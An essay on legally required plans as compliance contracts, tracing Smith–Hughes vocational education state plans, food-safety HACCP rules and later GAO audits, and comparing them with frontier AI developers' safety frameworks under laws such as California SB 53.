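# Required Plans as Compliance Contracts: From Smith–Hughes State Plans to AI Safety Frameworks

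## What a required plan is and when it works as a contract

A required plan is a document that a law requires a state or company to write, setting out how it will meet the law's aims. American states have written such plans since 1917 to receive federal money for vocational education, and they write them today to take part in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A plan that a state files with a federal agency, usually in return for money, is called a state plan. Companies write required plans too. Meat packers write them for food inspectors, and chemical plants write them for the agencies that try to prevent explosions and toxic leaks. Most recently, laws in the European Union and several American states have required the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to write plans for controlling the severe risks of those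 models.

Legislators can make someone write a plan much more easily than they can make the author think while writing it or act on it afterwards. A state or company can satisfy many planning laws by declaring, section by section, that it accepts the law's conditions. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of American food, chemical and pollution rules, warned that firms may treat planning as "a paper exercise" to avoid effective but costly plans. A plan's effect depends first on the kind of sentence its author writes in it.

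### Assurances and commitments

Suppose that a regulation obliges meat processors to plan how they will keep meat cold enough to stop harmful bacteria from growing. One processor writes: "The company maintains adequate temperature controls in all storage areas, in accordance with the regulation." Another writes: "Staff will log the temperature of every cold room each hour and will destroy any meat from a room that stays above 4 °C for two hours." (Both sentences are invented.)

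The first sentence is an assurance, which states that its author meets or will meet a legal requirement but doesn't explain how. The second is a commitment, which is specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the author kept it. An inspector can compare the second sentence with the temperature log and the waste records to show whether the company kept its commitment. With only the first sentence, the inspector must decide what "adequate" means, and the company may disagree.

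The first processor's assurance may be true, since it might run excellent cold rooms. A commitment may also be a poor one, as it would be if two hours were far too long for minced beef. The vagueness can also start with the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer point out that when a rule requires only "appropriate" procedures, neither the firm nor the inspector may know what would count, and some inspectors may come to interpret the ambiguity in the firm's favour. But a regulator who spells out every step removes the flexibility that was the reason for asking for a plan.

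### What a reviewer can find out

A reviewer can test a plan in three ways. In a conformity review, the reviewer checks that the plan contains what the law requires. An official can do this at a desk with a list of headings. The check will expose a missing section but not one that is present and wrong, so both of the processors above would pass.

In a substantive review, the reviewer checks whether the plan would achieve its purpose if its author carried it out. This is where someone would question the two-hour limit or notice a hazard the author had overlooked. The reviewer needs roughly the author's expertise, but still doesn't learn whether anyone opened the plan again after filing it.

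In a performance review, the reviewer checks whether the plan's author did what it committed to do, and what resulted. The reviewer needs access to the site or to reliable records. The plan must also contain commitments, because a reviewer can't check an assurance against events. A company that faithfully carries out a bad plan can pass for years, particularly when the harm is rare, since even a chemical plant with a poor safety plan will go most years without an explosion.

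Agencies often have the means for one of these reviews but not another. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry processors to write plans under a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The processor identifies the points at which it can control contamination, sets a limit for each, monitors them, and specifies what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. The department kept inspectors in every plant, but according to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors that Coglianese and Lazer draw on, those inspectors could judge only whether a plant was carrying out its plan, not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, slightly less than 1% of the total, it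 found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 the cause was an incomplete hazard analysis.

Once a year, an inspector visited each fish processor regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. The inspector looked at a single product line, and in about half the cases that line was not running, so the performance review consisted only of reading records the company itself kept.

The Department of Agriculture found that *Salmonella* in the meat it sampled fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules requiring the plans took effect. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that health officials track also fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes, but they are some evidence that even incomplete plans can help.

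### Why legislators ask for plans

Because plans are so hard to check, legislators might do better to order companies to take particular precautions where they can. A regulator can require a specific technology or method, which works when firms are alike and someone in government knows the right method. Or a regulator can limit results, such as emissions from a chimney, and let the firm choose the means, which works when the agency can measure the results at a reasonable cost.

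The third option is management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks instead of prescribing measures or results. Coglianese and Lazer find the case for it strongest when the other two options fail because firms differ widely or change quickly and the agency cannot readily measure the outcome. Food safety meets both conditions. The Food and Drug Administration observed that even among juice makers, no two processors use the same source of materials or the same technique, and perishable food must sometimes leave the plant before the laboratory results come back. The people who run a production line also know its risks better than visiting officials do.

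Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, extend the argument to AI. Developers keep altering their models, and customers use general-purpose models in more ways than any fixed test could cover. Simple prohibitions can also fail, since a system barred from using race as a variable can still discriminate if it picks up the same pattern from postcodes. So they favour required planning, provided regulators or other outsiders audit it, because unaudited firms tend to "go through the motions".

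The firm's superior knowledge is both the reason to ask it for a plan and a reason to distrust that plan. A firm that alone knows of a hazard can leave it out, and is most tempted to do so when the remedy is expensive. Coglianese and Lazer model the incentives as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan. Planning costs *C*, and refusing brings an expected penalty *P*₁. If the firm plans, it learns *M*, its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and then decides whether to carry it out. Failing to do so brings an expected penalty *P*₂. The firm will therefore carry out its plan if *M* is greater than −*P*₂, meaning that it either gains by doing so or loses less than the expected penalty.

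Some firms expect to profit from planning and do profit from acting on the plan, so they need no law. Others would profit from acting on a plan but do not expect planning to be worth its cost. Requiring these firms to plan is enough, because they will then act out of self-interest. In the situation the two authors consider most common, however, the firm expects to lose by planning and would also lose by acting on the plan. The regulator then has to be able to judge the planning and enforce the plan. If it cannot judge the planning, it will receive plans that minimise the firm's costs, and if it cannot enforce the plans, firms will not carry out the costly ones.

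Enforcement can discourage planning. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, so the firm will choose not to plan. Penalizing firms for shelving plans, but not for failing to plan, can therefore reduce planning. A firm that has to plan anyway gains by hiding what it finds.

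### Plans for money and plans by command

American grant programmes closely follow the steps of a contract, in which one party makes a conditional offer, the other accepts, both perform, and each has a remedy if the other fails. Congress offers money on conditions, a state accepts by filing a plan, the federal agency approves the plan and pays, and the agency can withhold the money if the state breaks the conditions. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), a Medicaid case, the Supreme Court recalled that early courts described federal grants "not as commands but as contracts". One of its examples was the Cumberland Road, the first major federal highway. Ohio took over a stretch of the road on condition that it charge no tolls on wagons carrying federal property. When the two sides disagreed about the scope of that exemption, the Court in 1845 settled the dispute by asking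 what the parties had expected when they made the bargain. Writers on education use the same language. Lewis and Overman (2008), in *State Plans for Implementing Programs of Study*, call the vocational state plan "essentially a contract".

The Supreme Court also set out limits to the comparison. A state must accept the conditions voluntarily and knowingly, so Congress must state them clearly in advance. An agreement between a state and the federal government also resembles a treaty between two sovereigns more than a commercial contract. The people a treaty benefits usually cannot sue to enforce it. Likewise, the typical remedy for a broken grant condition is for the federal government to stop paying.

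A compliance contract is a required plan that mainly records its author's acceptance of the other party's conditions. It needs to contain only assurances, but it is useful because the funder can cite the state's signature when it withholds money. However, it adds no terms to those already in the statute, so it can change the author's behavior only where the statute's conditions apply and someone enforces them.

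Congress can command a plan when it regulates commerce, but it can only bargain for one when it spends money. A meat packer cannot escape the planning rules by forgoing a grant. It must comply or leave the business, and its duties bind it before it writes the plan. An assurance in such a plan only repeats an existing duty. The plan can add something only through commitments, and only if the law holds the author to them. California's law does so by requiring large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their plans, according to the statutory text that the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This is an odd sort of contract, because one party drafts the terms on which the other will judge it and has every reason to draft them loosely. If that party writes only assurances, and the agency accepts the filing without looking further,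 a commanded plan also becomes a compliance contract.

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law defines them differently, and California's includes anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A safety framework is a frontier developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Most cover models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, have advanced cyber capabilities, or act autonomously. Frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes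 wide differences in where developers set these thresholds, how often they test, and what they commit to do in the worst case. Some commit to measures that include deleting the model, and others only to pausing its development. Pausing is expensive, and Schuett, an AI governance researcher cited in the paper on China, argues that the expense gives developers strong incentives for superficial compliance. In the model above, this means *M* is heavily negative.

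### Four questions to put to a required plan

The plan's author may be a state that wants money or a company that wants to avoid government interference. The author may know things that no one else does, and may also have copied the plan from the agency's own form.

Required plans differ in who checks them and when. An agency may approve plans before they take effect, keep them on file, or read them only after an accident. Canada required advance approval of fish processors' plans and the United States did not, apparently because the American agency had less money to review them. A government can also leave the checking to private auditors whom the firm chooses and pays. This saves public money, but the auditors have a motive to please their clients, so the government must watch them as well as the firm.

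In a grant programme, ordinarily only the funder can enforce the plan. Under other laws, an attorney general, a court or a private citizen may be able to enforce it. If the plan is secret, outsiders may not know that there is anything to enforce.

For a required plan to work as a contract, the parties must be able to recognise a breach, and the enforcer must be willing to impose the sanction for it. That sanction may be a loss of funds, a fine or an order to improve. California's law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

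## State plans under the Smith–Hughes Act, 1917 to 1963

President Woodrow Wilson signed the Smith–Hughes Act on 23 February 1917. The Act offered states annual grants for teaching agriculture, home economics and the skilled trades in public schools. To collect the money, a state had to write a plan and get it approved by a new federal agency, the Federal Board for Vocational Education. Congress had passed the bill without a dissenting vote, according to Schulz's *Vocational Education in the United States* (1931), a Library of Congress study. A presidential commission had found that no more than 1% of the roughly 12.5 million Americans working in agriculture were adequately prepared for it, and that industry depended on craftsmen trained in Germany and other countries. Charles Prosser was running the Board's staff by 1918. He had written most of the bill, according to Central Tech, a vocational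 school in Oklahoma.

The Federal Board for Vocational Education wrote in its second annual report (1918) that Congress had given the states education grants without restrictions in the early nineteenth century, and that the states had wasted part of the money. Later grants came with conditions, but most states spent them through a single college, which federal officials could deal with directly. The Smith–Hughes money would go to rural high schools, city trade schools, evening classes and teacher-training colleges. Federal officials could not deal with each of these, and by tradition the states ran their own schools. Congress therefore made one board in each state accountable for the money, and the plan recorded what that board committed to do with it.

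### The terms of the Act

*Plans for Vocational Education in Minnesota* (Phillips, 1917) included the whole Act alongside the state's plan so that schools could read the federal terms and Minnesota's response together. To join under section 5, a state had to accept the Act through its legislature and name a board of at least three members to work with the Federal Board. If the legislature did not meet in 1917, the governor could accept the Act temporarily.

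For the year ending in June 1918, Congress provided $500,000 for the salaries of agriculture teachers and their supervisors, $500,000 for the salaries of teachers of trades, industrial subjects and home economics, and $500,000 for training teachers in all these fields. It divided the agricultural money among the states by rural population, the trade money by urban population and the training money by total population. It set aside another $160,000 to guarantee every state at least $5,000 from each fund. The three main sums were to grow to a combined $7 million a year by 1926.

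Section 8 required each state's plan to set out the kinds of vocational education the state would pay for, the schools and their equipment, the courses, the teaching methods, the qualifications of teachers, and the state's arrangements for training teachers and supervising agricultural education. The Federal Board had to approve any plan it found "in conformity with the provisions and purposes of this Act".

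By having the Board test plans against the Act's "purposes" as well as its provisions, Congress gave it a reason to consider whether a plan would work. Testing plans against the provisions alone would have required only a conformity review. When state officials asked whether the Board could reject a plan that gave every community a little money, it answered that it would disapprove any plan that spread funds too thinly to promote vocational education. It also claimed the right to refuse a plan whose courses of study would not, in its judgement, accomplish what Congress wanted. On paper, then, the Board had the power to conduct a substantive review.

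Section 9 required the state or local community to match federal money dollar for dollar. The Board defended this by arguing that people look after what they have invested in. The same section limited the two salary funds to teachers and supervisors who met the minimum qualifications in the state's approved plan. The Board noted that officials could track money for salaries much more easily than money for general upkeep.

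In sections 10 to 12, Congress dictated part of the plan's text. Every plan had to say that the schools would be under public control, that their controlling purpose would be "to fit for useful employment", and that the teaching would be below college grade and suit people over 14. A state could meet these requirements by copying them into its plan, which made them assurances. Other required terms were numerical. Agricultural pupils had to do at least six months of supervised farm work a year, and day schools for trades had to run for nine months a year and thirty hours a week, with at least half the time on practical work. An inspector could check these figures, but a state that wrote them into its plan promised nothing beyond what the statute already required.

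In the same sections, Congress also left each state to propose its own minimums for school equipment, annual spending and teacher experience, which the Federal Board then approved. A state could therefore add terms to the bargain and help write the standard by which others would judge it, as a frontier developer does under California's AI law.

Each year the Board had to determine whether each state was using the money properly, or was prepared to, and certify the states that qualified by 1 January. The Treasury then paid those states in quarterly instalments, and the state boards reimbursed schools for money they had already spent. Under section 16, the Board could withhold a state's allotment if the state was not spending the money for the Act's purposes and under its conditions. The state could appeal only to Congress. If Congress did not order payment, the money went back to the Treasury.

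### Forty-eight approvals in four months

The Board first met on 21 July 1917. In the second half of August it held hearings in Washington with state officials, whose questions became the basis of its first written policies. By 31 December all 48 states had accepted the Act, submitted plans and received approval. The Board said this took four months.

The Board's staff had helped write the plans it was approving. The Board acknowledged that they had done more "in the way of formulating a working plan" than they would need to once the states had more experience and larger staffs. That was probably unavoidable, since few states had anyone who had done this before and all of them would have lost time by waiting. But reviewers who have helped draft a document are badly placed to find fault with it, so the 48 approvals are weak evidence that the plans were good. They may show mainly that federal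 staff had explained to each state what would pass.

The Board called these approvals preliminary. An approved state would get its first instalment early, and the Board would find out "as soon as practicable" whether the state was keeping to the Act. This moved the serious test from the plan to what the state did after approval.

Many states also accepted the Act before the Board had formulated any general policies and before studying their own needs, as the Board conceded. Minnesota's legislature accepted it on 21 April 1917, three months before the Board first met. Some states then discovered that they could not pay for administration or match the federal grants, and had to wait for their legislatures to meet again. The Supreme Court now requires a state to accept the conditions of a grant knowingly, but much of what these states accepted in 1917 did not yet exist. Their one protection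 was that they could decline to file a plan and forgo the money if they were unhappy with the Board's policies.

### Partner, purchaser and trustee

The same report described the Board's relationship with the states in several ways. It called the federal and state boards "partners", each with duties that the law specified. It said the national government was deeply interested in vocational education and should "so to speak, purchase a degree of participation" in it. It described a state board that passed money on to schools as "subletting the contract", and also as a trustee of federal funds.

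Of these descriptions, the contract fits the Board's procedures best. Before paying, the Board asked whether the federal government was willing to accept the plan and whether the state would, or could, carry it out. No money belonged to a state "as of right". The Board wanted plans to cover a single year so that the states could improve them, and it insisted that all official communications be in writing so that there would be a record of everything the two sides had agreed. Either side could propose changes, which took effect if the other consented. (The annual cycle did not last everywhere. By 1932 Iowa was writing its plan for five years.)

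The partners were unequal, however, because the Board alone interpreted the Act and could change what a state had agreed to by changing its interpretation. For example, Congress had reserved a third of the trade and home economics money for part-time classes for workers who had "entered upon employment". From July 1918 the Board allowed these classes to include people who had only a written agreement to start a job. The ruling helped the states by making the classes easier to fill, but the Board did not need their consent to make it.

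The Board still insisted that it had "entirely preserved" the autonomy of the states. It said that it dealt only with the board each state's lawmakers had set up. It also said that it dealt with standards and policies, not particular schools or people, so it had no say in which college trained the teachers or which high schools got the money. Finally, it said that it judged each plan by conditions in that state instead of imposing one plan on the country. This argument is sound on the choice of schools but weaker on what the schools taught, because the Board judged courses of study, methods of instruction, equipment and teacher training.

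### Minnesota's plan

Minnesota's high school board adopted its plan on 2 November 1917, and the Federal Board approved it on 18 December. The state stood to receive $33,650 in the first year. E. M. Phillips, its director of vocational education, explained that the plan only had to agree with the Act as the Federal Board had interpreted it in Memoranda A, B, C and D. These memoranda bound the states "in the same manner as the law itself". The published booklet contained the Act and the state's plan, but Phillips left out the memoranda because they were too long.

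Minnesota copied much of its plan from the Act. It listed the same general conditions separately for agriculture, industry and home economics. These were public control, training for useful employment, teaching below college grade, pupils over 14, and a state or local dollar to match each federal one. It also copied the nine-month year and thirty-hour week for trade schools, the minimum of 144 hours a year for part-time classes, and the minimum age of 16 for evening schools.

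Other terms in Minnesota's plan match policies that the Federal Board for Vocational Education printed in its 1918 report, and probably reached the state through the memoranda. The Act allowed shorter hours in towns of fewer than 25,000 people if the Board agreed. The Board thought that home economics classes there should never fall below 25 hours a week, and Minnesota adopted 25 hours for both home economics and trades. The Board had observed that trade schools usually gave half their time to practical work, 30 to 35% to related subjects such as mathematics, and 15 to 20% to English, civics and the like. Minnesota used the same percentages for its agricultural courses, although the Board had described a different division for agriculture. In nearly identical passages, the state and the Board both limited evening school teaching to the occupation "in which the worker is engaged as his daily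 employment" or to subjects leading to promotion in it.

Minnesota's own contribution is clearest in agriculture, where the state already had experience. To qualify, a high school had to be in a farming community and draw at least a quarter of its pupils from farm homes. The state would fund no more than 25 schools in the first year. Each needed at least 1,500 square feet of floor space, divided into a laboratory, a machinery room and a store room. It had to spend at least $1,500 a year of non-federal money, including what it paid its agriculture teachers. The teachers would work year-round, and every pupil would run a farming project of commercial value each year. A state supervisor would visit each school at least twice a year.

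None of these figures appears in the Act or in the Board's published policies, although federal staff may have suggested some of them. They are full commitments because an inspector could check them by measuring the rooms and counting the visits, and because Minnesota would not have been bound by them if it had left them out of its plan.

The plan was much vaguer on the trades. Phillips admitted that the state had attempted so little trade training that it faced an almost entirely new problem. A trade school's equipment had to be "acceptable to the State Board as adequate", and its spending had to satisfy the same board that standards were reasonable. The Federal Board could learn from these terms only that Minnesota would use its judgement. The Federal Board allowed this because it had decided that most states could not yet set numerical standards for equipment and spending. For the time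 being, it would hold them responsible only for making sure that both were adequate.

Minnesota's plan left the section on training trade teachers almost empty, although the Act required "plans for the training of teachers". From January 1919 new trade teachers would have to complete an established training course, but no such course existed. The state promised to hire someone to recruit skilled workers, teach them to teach, and help set up proper courses. It gave no details of the courses, the hours of instruction or the graduation requirements, but promised to supply them by 1 January 1919. The Federal Board approved the plan more than a year before that date.

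### What the plans secured

The plans had the most force where money depended directly on a fact that someone could check. Teachers' qualifications are the best example. In Minnesota, an agriculture teacher needed a university course in the subject, professional training, a state licence and two years of practical experience. A trade teacher had to be between 25 and 40 years old and have exceptional skill, usually shown by three years' work beyond apprenticeship. If a school hired someone who fell short, it could not claim federal money for the salary. Even for teachers' qualifications, the Board at first allowed exceptions in agriculture and home economics. States could accept successful teaching experience in place of the required training for teachers already employed, provided they completed the training within a reasonable time.

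The plans also helped keep the money to its stated purpose, within limits the Board explained in detail. Teacher-training funds could help pay for brooms, ink, seeds and other consumable supplies, but not for typewriters, lantern slides or other items meant to last from year to year. A college could not charge a share of its ordinary heating and lighting to the programme, and a state could not use federal money to replace what it already spent on vocational education. Minnesota repeated the rule against replacing existing spending for the agricultural schools run by its university, which had to use the aid to extend their work rather than make it cheaper.

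State supervision grew because the Federal Board could not supervise schools itself. The Board had two agents in each of five regions, another in Atlanta who dealt with agricultural education for Black pupils, and a few specialists in Washington. They could visit schools, but only to check whether the state board was doing its job. The states therefore had to hire supervisors, approve schools one by one and pay only those that qualified. The fourth annual report of the Federal Board for Vocational Education (1920) includes a table of the schools that applied for federal money, divided into those that state boards had approved and those they had not. From such a table, a federal official could at least see whether a state was rejecting any schools.

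For its annual check, the Board relied mostly on the completed forms, sworn accounts and copies of rulings that the states sent it. It considered these along with its agents' reports and the schools' published catalogues when it reviewed each state's plan for the following year. This performance review was fairly thorough for a small agency, but it measured little of what happened to the pupils. The Board had named several signs that a school was truly vocational, including how many pupils entered the occupation they had trained for and how efficient they were in it. But the minimum list of statistics it required from the states covered only the hours a school was open, the share of time spent on vocational subjects, enrolment and attendance.

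### Whether a state ever lost its money

States regularly failed to spend all the money they received, and section 15 required the Board to deduct the unspent sum from the next year's payment. In 1917–18, for instance, Iowa received $12,138 for training teachers and spent none of it. Its allotment for the following year was $16,994, so the Board had to send only the difference, about $4,855. The Board explained that it left the balance with the state to avoid moving the money twice, and that the rule kept funds from accumulating. Iowa could not build up two years' money, but it faced no penalty for failing to carry out its plan.

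It is unclear whether the Board ever withheld a Smith–Hughes allotment under section 16. The threat could have worked without being carried out, since the states' prompt acceptance in 1917 shows how much they wanted the grants. But withholding an allotment would have hurt schools that had already paid their teachers expecting reimbursement, and it would have set back the programme the Board existed to promote.

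The federal government recovered vocational money from Utah in *Utah State Board for Vocational Education v. United States*, a federal appeals court case (Huxman, 1961). The money came from emergency laws of the 1940s that paid for training defence workers, not from the Smith–Hughes Act. The federal Office of Education had approved the plans Utah submitted. Under these laws, the federal government reimbursed the full cost of approved training, including rent for extra space.

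In 1942 the school board in Provo leased two buildings from the county fair association for $500 a month. The lease required the association to return all of the rent to the board, first whatever the board needed for repairs and equipment and then the balance. Over about three years the association received $17,500 in federal money and returned all of it. The board put the money into a "Vocational Fund Account" and spent it on a concrete floor, repairs to barracks, and classes in sewing, typing and business administration. The defence training laws authorised none of this. Utah argued that once the county had received its rent, it was free to donate the money to a local school. Huxman agreed that a county could do that, but held that this one had not, because the lease was a lease in name only. He upheld the judgement against the state.

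The case shows that federal courts would make a state return money it had received under an approved plan and spent on something else, but not that a state would have to pay for teaching badly or neglecting the rest of its plan. The government won some sixteen years after the programme ended by tracing how the money was spent, which was also what the Smith–Hughes accounts recorded best.

### Criticism and the Board's defence

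Since the Board had helped to write the plans and then approved every one of them, a critic could fairly ask whether its approval meant much. The Board answered that the states were new to the work and would need less help over time. It also saw approval as the start of a relationship in which standards would rise each year. Minnesota's plan, which Phillips called "initial and tentative", gives this view some support. Nobody in the state had much experience in the field, so a detailed plan might only have committed Minnesota to its early mistakes.

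The complaint that Washington was taking over the schools drew a firmer reply, that the planning system had preserved the states' autonomy. Schulz, who based his study partly on the Board's research, repeated this in 1931. He wrote that the states submitted a plan for agricultural education and then had adequate freedom to run the details to suit their own conditions. This is hard to reconcile with memoranda that had the force of law, but it does describe the part of Minnesota's plan on farm schools.

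The states' freedom also meant that a segregated state could write a lower standard for its Black pupils into its plan and still satisfy the Board. When asked whether it would accept different standards for Black and white schools, the Board replied that it would wherever a state kept them separate. It reasoned that social and economic conditions varied, as it had when it accepted different standards from different states. But it refused to fund any classes for pupils with disabilities or those it called delinquent, on the ground that Congress had intended to help "normal" citizens.

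A further weakness was that after thirteen years of plans and annual reports, nobody could say how much good the training did. The case for the programme still rested on enrolment and a guess about earnings. By 1930 more than a million people were attending the federally aided schools, and about 7,000 schools were receiving aid for agriculture. Schulz thought the programme had proved itself, but conceded that its value in dollars could not be measured accurately. He estimated instead that if an adequate programme added one cent a day to the earning power of all 45 million American workers, the country would gain $135 million a year, more than four times what it was spending. But only a small fraction of those workers were in the schools. For a million pupils, a cent a day comes to about $3 million a year, although former pupils would add to that.

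The plans could not show whether states were training people for the jobs available, because Congress had never required them to. Section 8 required a state to describe its schools, courses and teachers, but not which occupations needed workers, how many people it should train for each, or whether those it had already trained had found jobs. A state could therefore meet every requirement of the Act while preparing pupils for a trade that was disappearing. Minnesota did tell its trade schools to consider local industrial needs "so far as possible", but a reviewer could not test that assurance.

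The Depression made this omission harder to ignore. In September 1936 President Franklin D. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Education. His *Transmittal to Congress of the Report of the Advisory Committee on Education* (Roosevelt, 1938) described its task as studying the experience under the existing programme, the relation of vocational training to general education and to economic and social conditions, and the need for expansion. He sent the committee's report to Congress on 23 February 1938, 21 years after Wilson signed the Act. The committee had to look beyond the state plans to do this work, because a plan could meet every requirement of section 8 without addressing whether its courses suited the economy.

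A panel of consultants reviewed vocational education again in the early 1960s, and the Office of Education published the panel's report as *Education for a changing world of work* (1963). Congress passed a new Vocational Education Act the same year, and GAO, its audit office, examined the resulting programme in 1974.

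## Vocational education plans after 1963, when Congress asked for real planning

Congress passed the Vocational Education Act of 1963 partly to make states connect their training to jobs, which the Smith–Hughes Act had not required. Its stated aim was to give people of all ages access to training that was "realistic in the light of actual or anticipated opportunities for gainful employment". The Act authorised grants of $60 million in the first year, rising to $225 million a year from 1967.

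### Planning for jobs

To receive its share, a state now had to explain how it would divide the money among schools and types of training. In dividing it, the state had to give "due consideration" to current and projected job openings and to the needs of every group and community in the state. The state board also had to arrange for public employment offices to tell schools about job prospects.

These terms were less strict than they appear. A state could meet the "due consideration" requirement by giving an assurance that it would consider the job figures. The Commissioner of Education, who ran the federal Office of Education, had less discretion to reject a plan than the old Federal Board, which could test plans against the purposes of the Smith–Hughes Act. Under the 1963 Act, the Commissioner "shall approve" any plan that met the listed conditions, and a state could challenge a rejection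 in a federal appeals court.

Congress asked for much more in the *Vocational Education Amendments of 1968*, which required each state to write an annual plan and a long-range plan covering three to five years. In the long-range plan, the state described its present and projected needs for vocational education and set objectives for meeting them. In the annual plan, it described the year's programmes, including those that received no federal money, and explained how far they would advance the long-range objectives. The state had to offer the public a hearing before filing its plan.

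Each state also had to set up an advisory council with members from business, labour, education and the public. Every year the council had to report on whether the state's programmes had met the objectives in its plans. The council formally reviewed performance but had no power over the money. It sent its report through the state board to the Commissioner, who did not have to act on it.

Congress also tightened the approval test. The Commissioner could approve a plan only after he had made specific findings that it complied with the law and was satisfied that "adequate procedures are set forth" to ensure that the state would carry it out. He was to judge this from the procedures the state had written down, so a state could try to satisfy him by describing more of them. Congress barred federal officials from controlling any school's curriculum or instruction, so the Commissioner could withhold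 federal money from a state but could not tell a college to drop a course that led to no jobs.

By 1972 there were signs that a plan could conform to the Act and leave much of its goal unmet. The General Accounting Office's *Training America's Labor Force* reviewed California, Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania. All four states had plans consistent with the Act and intended to train most high school students not going on to four-year colleges. State officials and consultants estimated that 80% of California's high school students needed vocational education and 20% were receiving it. In Pennsylvania, which had the smallest gap, the figures were 50% and 28%.

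This measure of need was crude, because GAO followed Congress in assuming that nearly everyone not heading for a four-year degree needed vocational training. Some of these students did not want it. In one large city, a machine-shop course used its $250,000 of equipment at only a third of capacity, although there were local jobs for its graduates. School officials blamed students' and parents' belief that the course produced second-class citizens.

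### What federal reviewers checked

GAO's auditors went back to the states in the 1973–74 school year and this time looked closely at planning. Their report, *What Is The Role Of Federal Assistance For Vocational Education?*, covers seven states: California, Kentucky, Minnesota, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. In fiscal year 1973, these states spent $146 million of the $482 million in federal vocational education money, or 30%. The auditors read state plans, local applications and federal directives, interviewed federal, state and local officials, and visited high schools, colleges, military installations and employers.

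Congress had told the Commissioner to satisfy himself that states would carry out their plans, but his staff reviewed the plans for conformity with the Act. Federal officials in ten regional offices told the auditors they verified that each plan contained the required statements of assurance. They did not compare a state's results with its earlier plans, because they thought the review was about what the state would do next.

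One reason was that the Office of Education had few people for the job. Early in the 1975 fiscal year, which began in July 1974, it had 32 people at headquarters and 33 in the regions assigned to vocational education. Each regional office had about three of these people to cover about five states. Regional officials said they could not independently verify the states' data or give the plans more than a superficial review. They relied on the states to monitor themselves. State officials said they did little to verify what local school authorities sent them, so a school district's assurance could reach Washington without anyone checking it.

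The Office of Education had begun a more demanding review in late 1972. Teams of five spent a week in each of 13 states, but only at the state's invitation. The Office never introduced the planned follow-up to check whether states had acted on the teams' recommendations. Officials blamed travel restrictions, staffing limits and a reorganisation that moved monitoring to the regions.

The Office seldom sent a plan back for substantive revision, and it had never withheld or terminated any state's funding. Regional officials also said that they did little or no evaluation of state programmes in operation, so they could not tell whether the states were doing what they had promised.

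### Plans that schools did not use

Local education agencies ran most of the courses, but the agencies that auditors asked about the state plan did not know it existed and had not helped write it. At least two states had set up separate planning systems because they found the data in the federal format inadequate for comprehensive planning. These states were evidently willing to plan, but they did it outside the document they sent to Washington.

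The state advisory councils also thought little of the plans. In 1974, 46 of them answered a questionnaire from the national advisory council, which concluded from their answers that the states were meeting the literal requirements of the law but not its spirit. The state councils had reason to be resentful, since most states showed them the plan only after writing it. But state officials, who had no such reason, also told the auditors that the plan's format did not make it an effective guide to performance.

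Several state plans contradicted themselves by proposing to train people for occupations that, according to the plans' own projections, would have too few openings. Regional officials said that an oversupply of workers in some fields and a shortage in others was not sufficient reason to question a plan. The lack of staff does not fully explain this, because a reviewer could have found the problem by comparing two parts of one document.

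Schools could keep a course going for reasons unrelated to jobs. One community college had not placed a photography graduate in a full-time job for two years. Members of its advisory committee knew of no local openings but had not recommended cutting the course. The head of the division defended it as the best photography programme in several states. Another state had paid a university to survey graduates and their employers. The response rate was high and the answers pointed to overtraining in particular occupations, but officials did not use the results.

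The seven states also gave the same assurance that, as the law required, they would consider job openings, the needs of different groups, the wealth of each area and the cost of its programmes when distributing their main federal grant. They then distributed the money in very different ways. One state divided its regular grant for education after high school entirely by enrolment, and an official said the 1968 criteria had not changed its method. Another gave money to 618 of its 620 school districts. In one county, the richest district had $14,037 of taxable property per student and the poorest had $4,338, but the state reimbursed both at the same rate for equipment and adult classes.

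State directors said they had understood the law to mean they should spread the money widely. The text partly supported this, since Congress had said it wanted training for people "in all communities". But that reading does not explain why a state would promise to weigh four criteria and then divide the money by enrolment alone.

Congress had more success when it set spending minimums in law. The 1968 amendments required states to spend at least 15% of their main grant on students with academic, social or economic disadvantages and at least 10% on disabled students. In 1973 states spent an average of 17% and 11%. Some fell below a minimum in a single year, which was lawful because they could carry money over. State officials told the auditors that they would have cut these programmes without the federal requirement. Since average spending was so close to the minimums, they probably influenced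 what states spent more than the plans did.

States did not add much of their own money in response to the requirement. In 1973, state and local governments spent $5.93 for each federal dollar across the main grant programme, but only $2.19 for disadvantaged students and $1.10 for disabled students.

### How far the audit's findings reach

GAO believed that many other states shared the problems it found. But it chose its seven states for their variety, not at random, and it warned against treating its findings as typical of places with different policies and practices. Nobody can calculate from these findings how many of the other 43 states filed plans they did not use.

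The findings about federal review probably apply more widely, because the auditors worked in five of the ten regional offices, and each office dealt with several states. These findings rest largely on officials' accounts of their own work. Regional staff may have had a reason to stress how short-handed they were, but they had little reason to falsely admit that they checked only for assurances.

The audit does not show that the federal money was wasted. Enrolment in vocational education rose from 4.6 million in 1964 to 12.1 million in 1973, and federal and state officials gave federal aid much of the credit. The aid could have had this effect without the plans. Officials in the Office of Education said states had treated the grants as another source of general revenue and used them mainly to maintain existing programmes.

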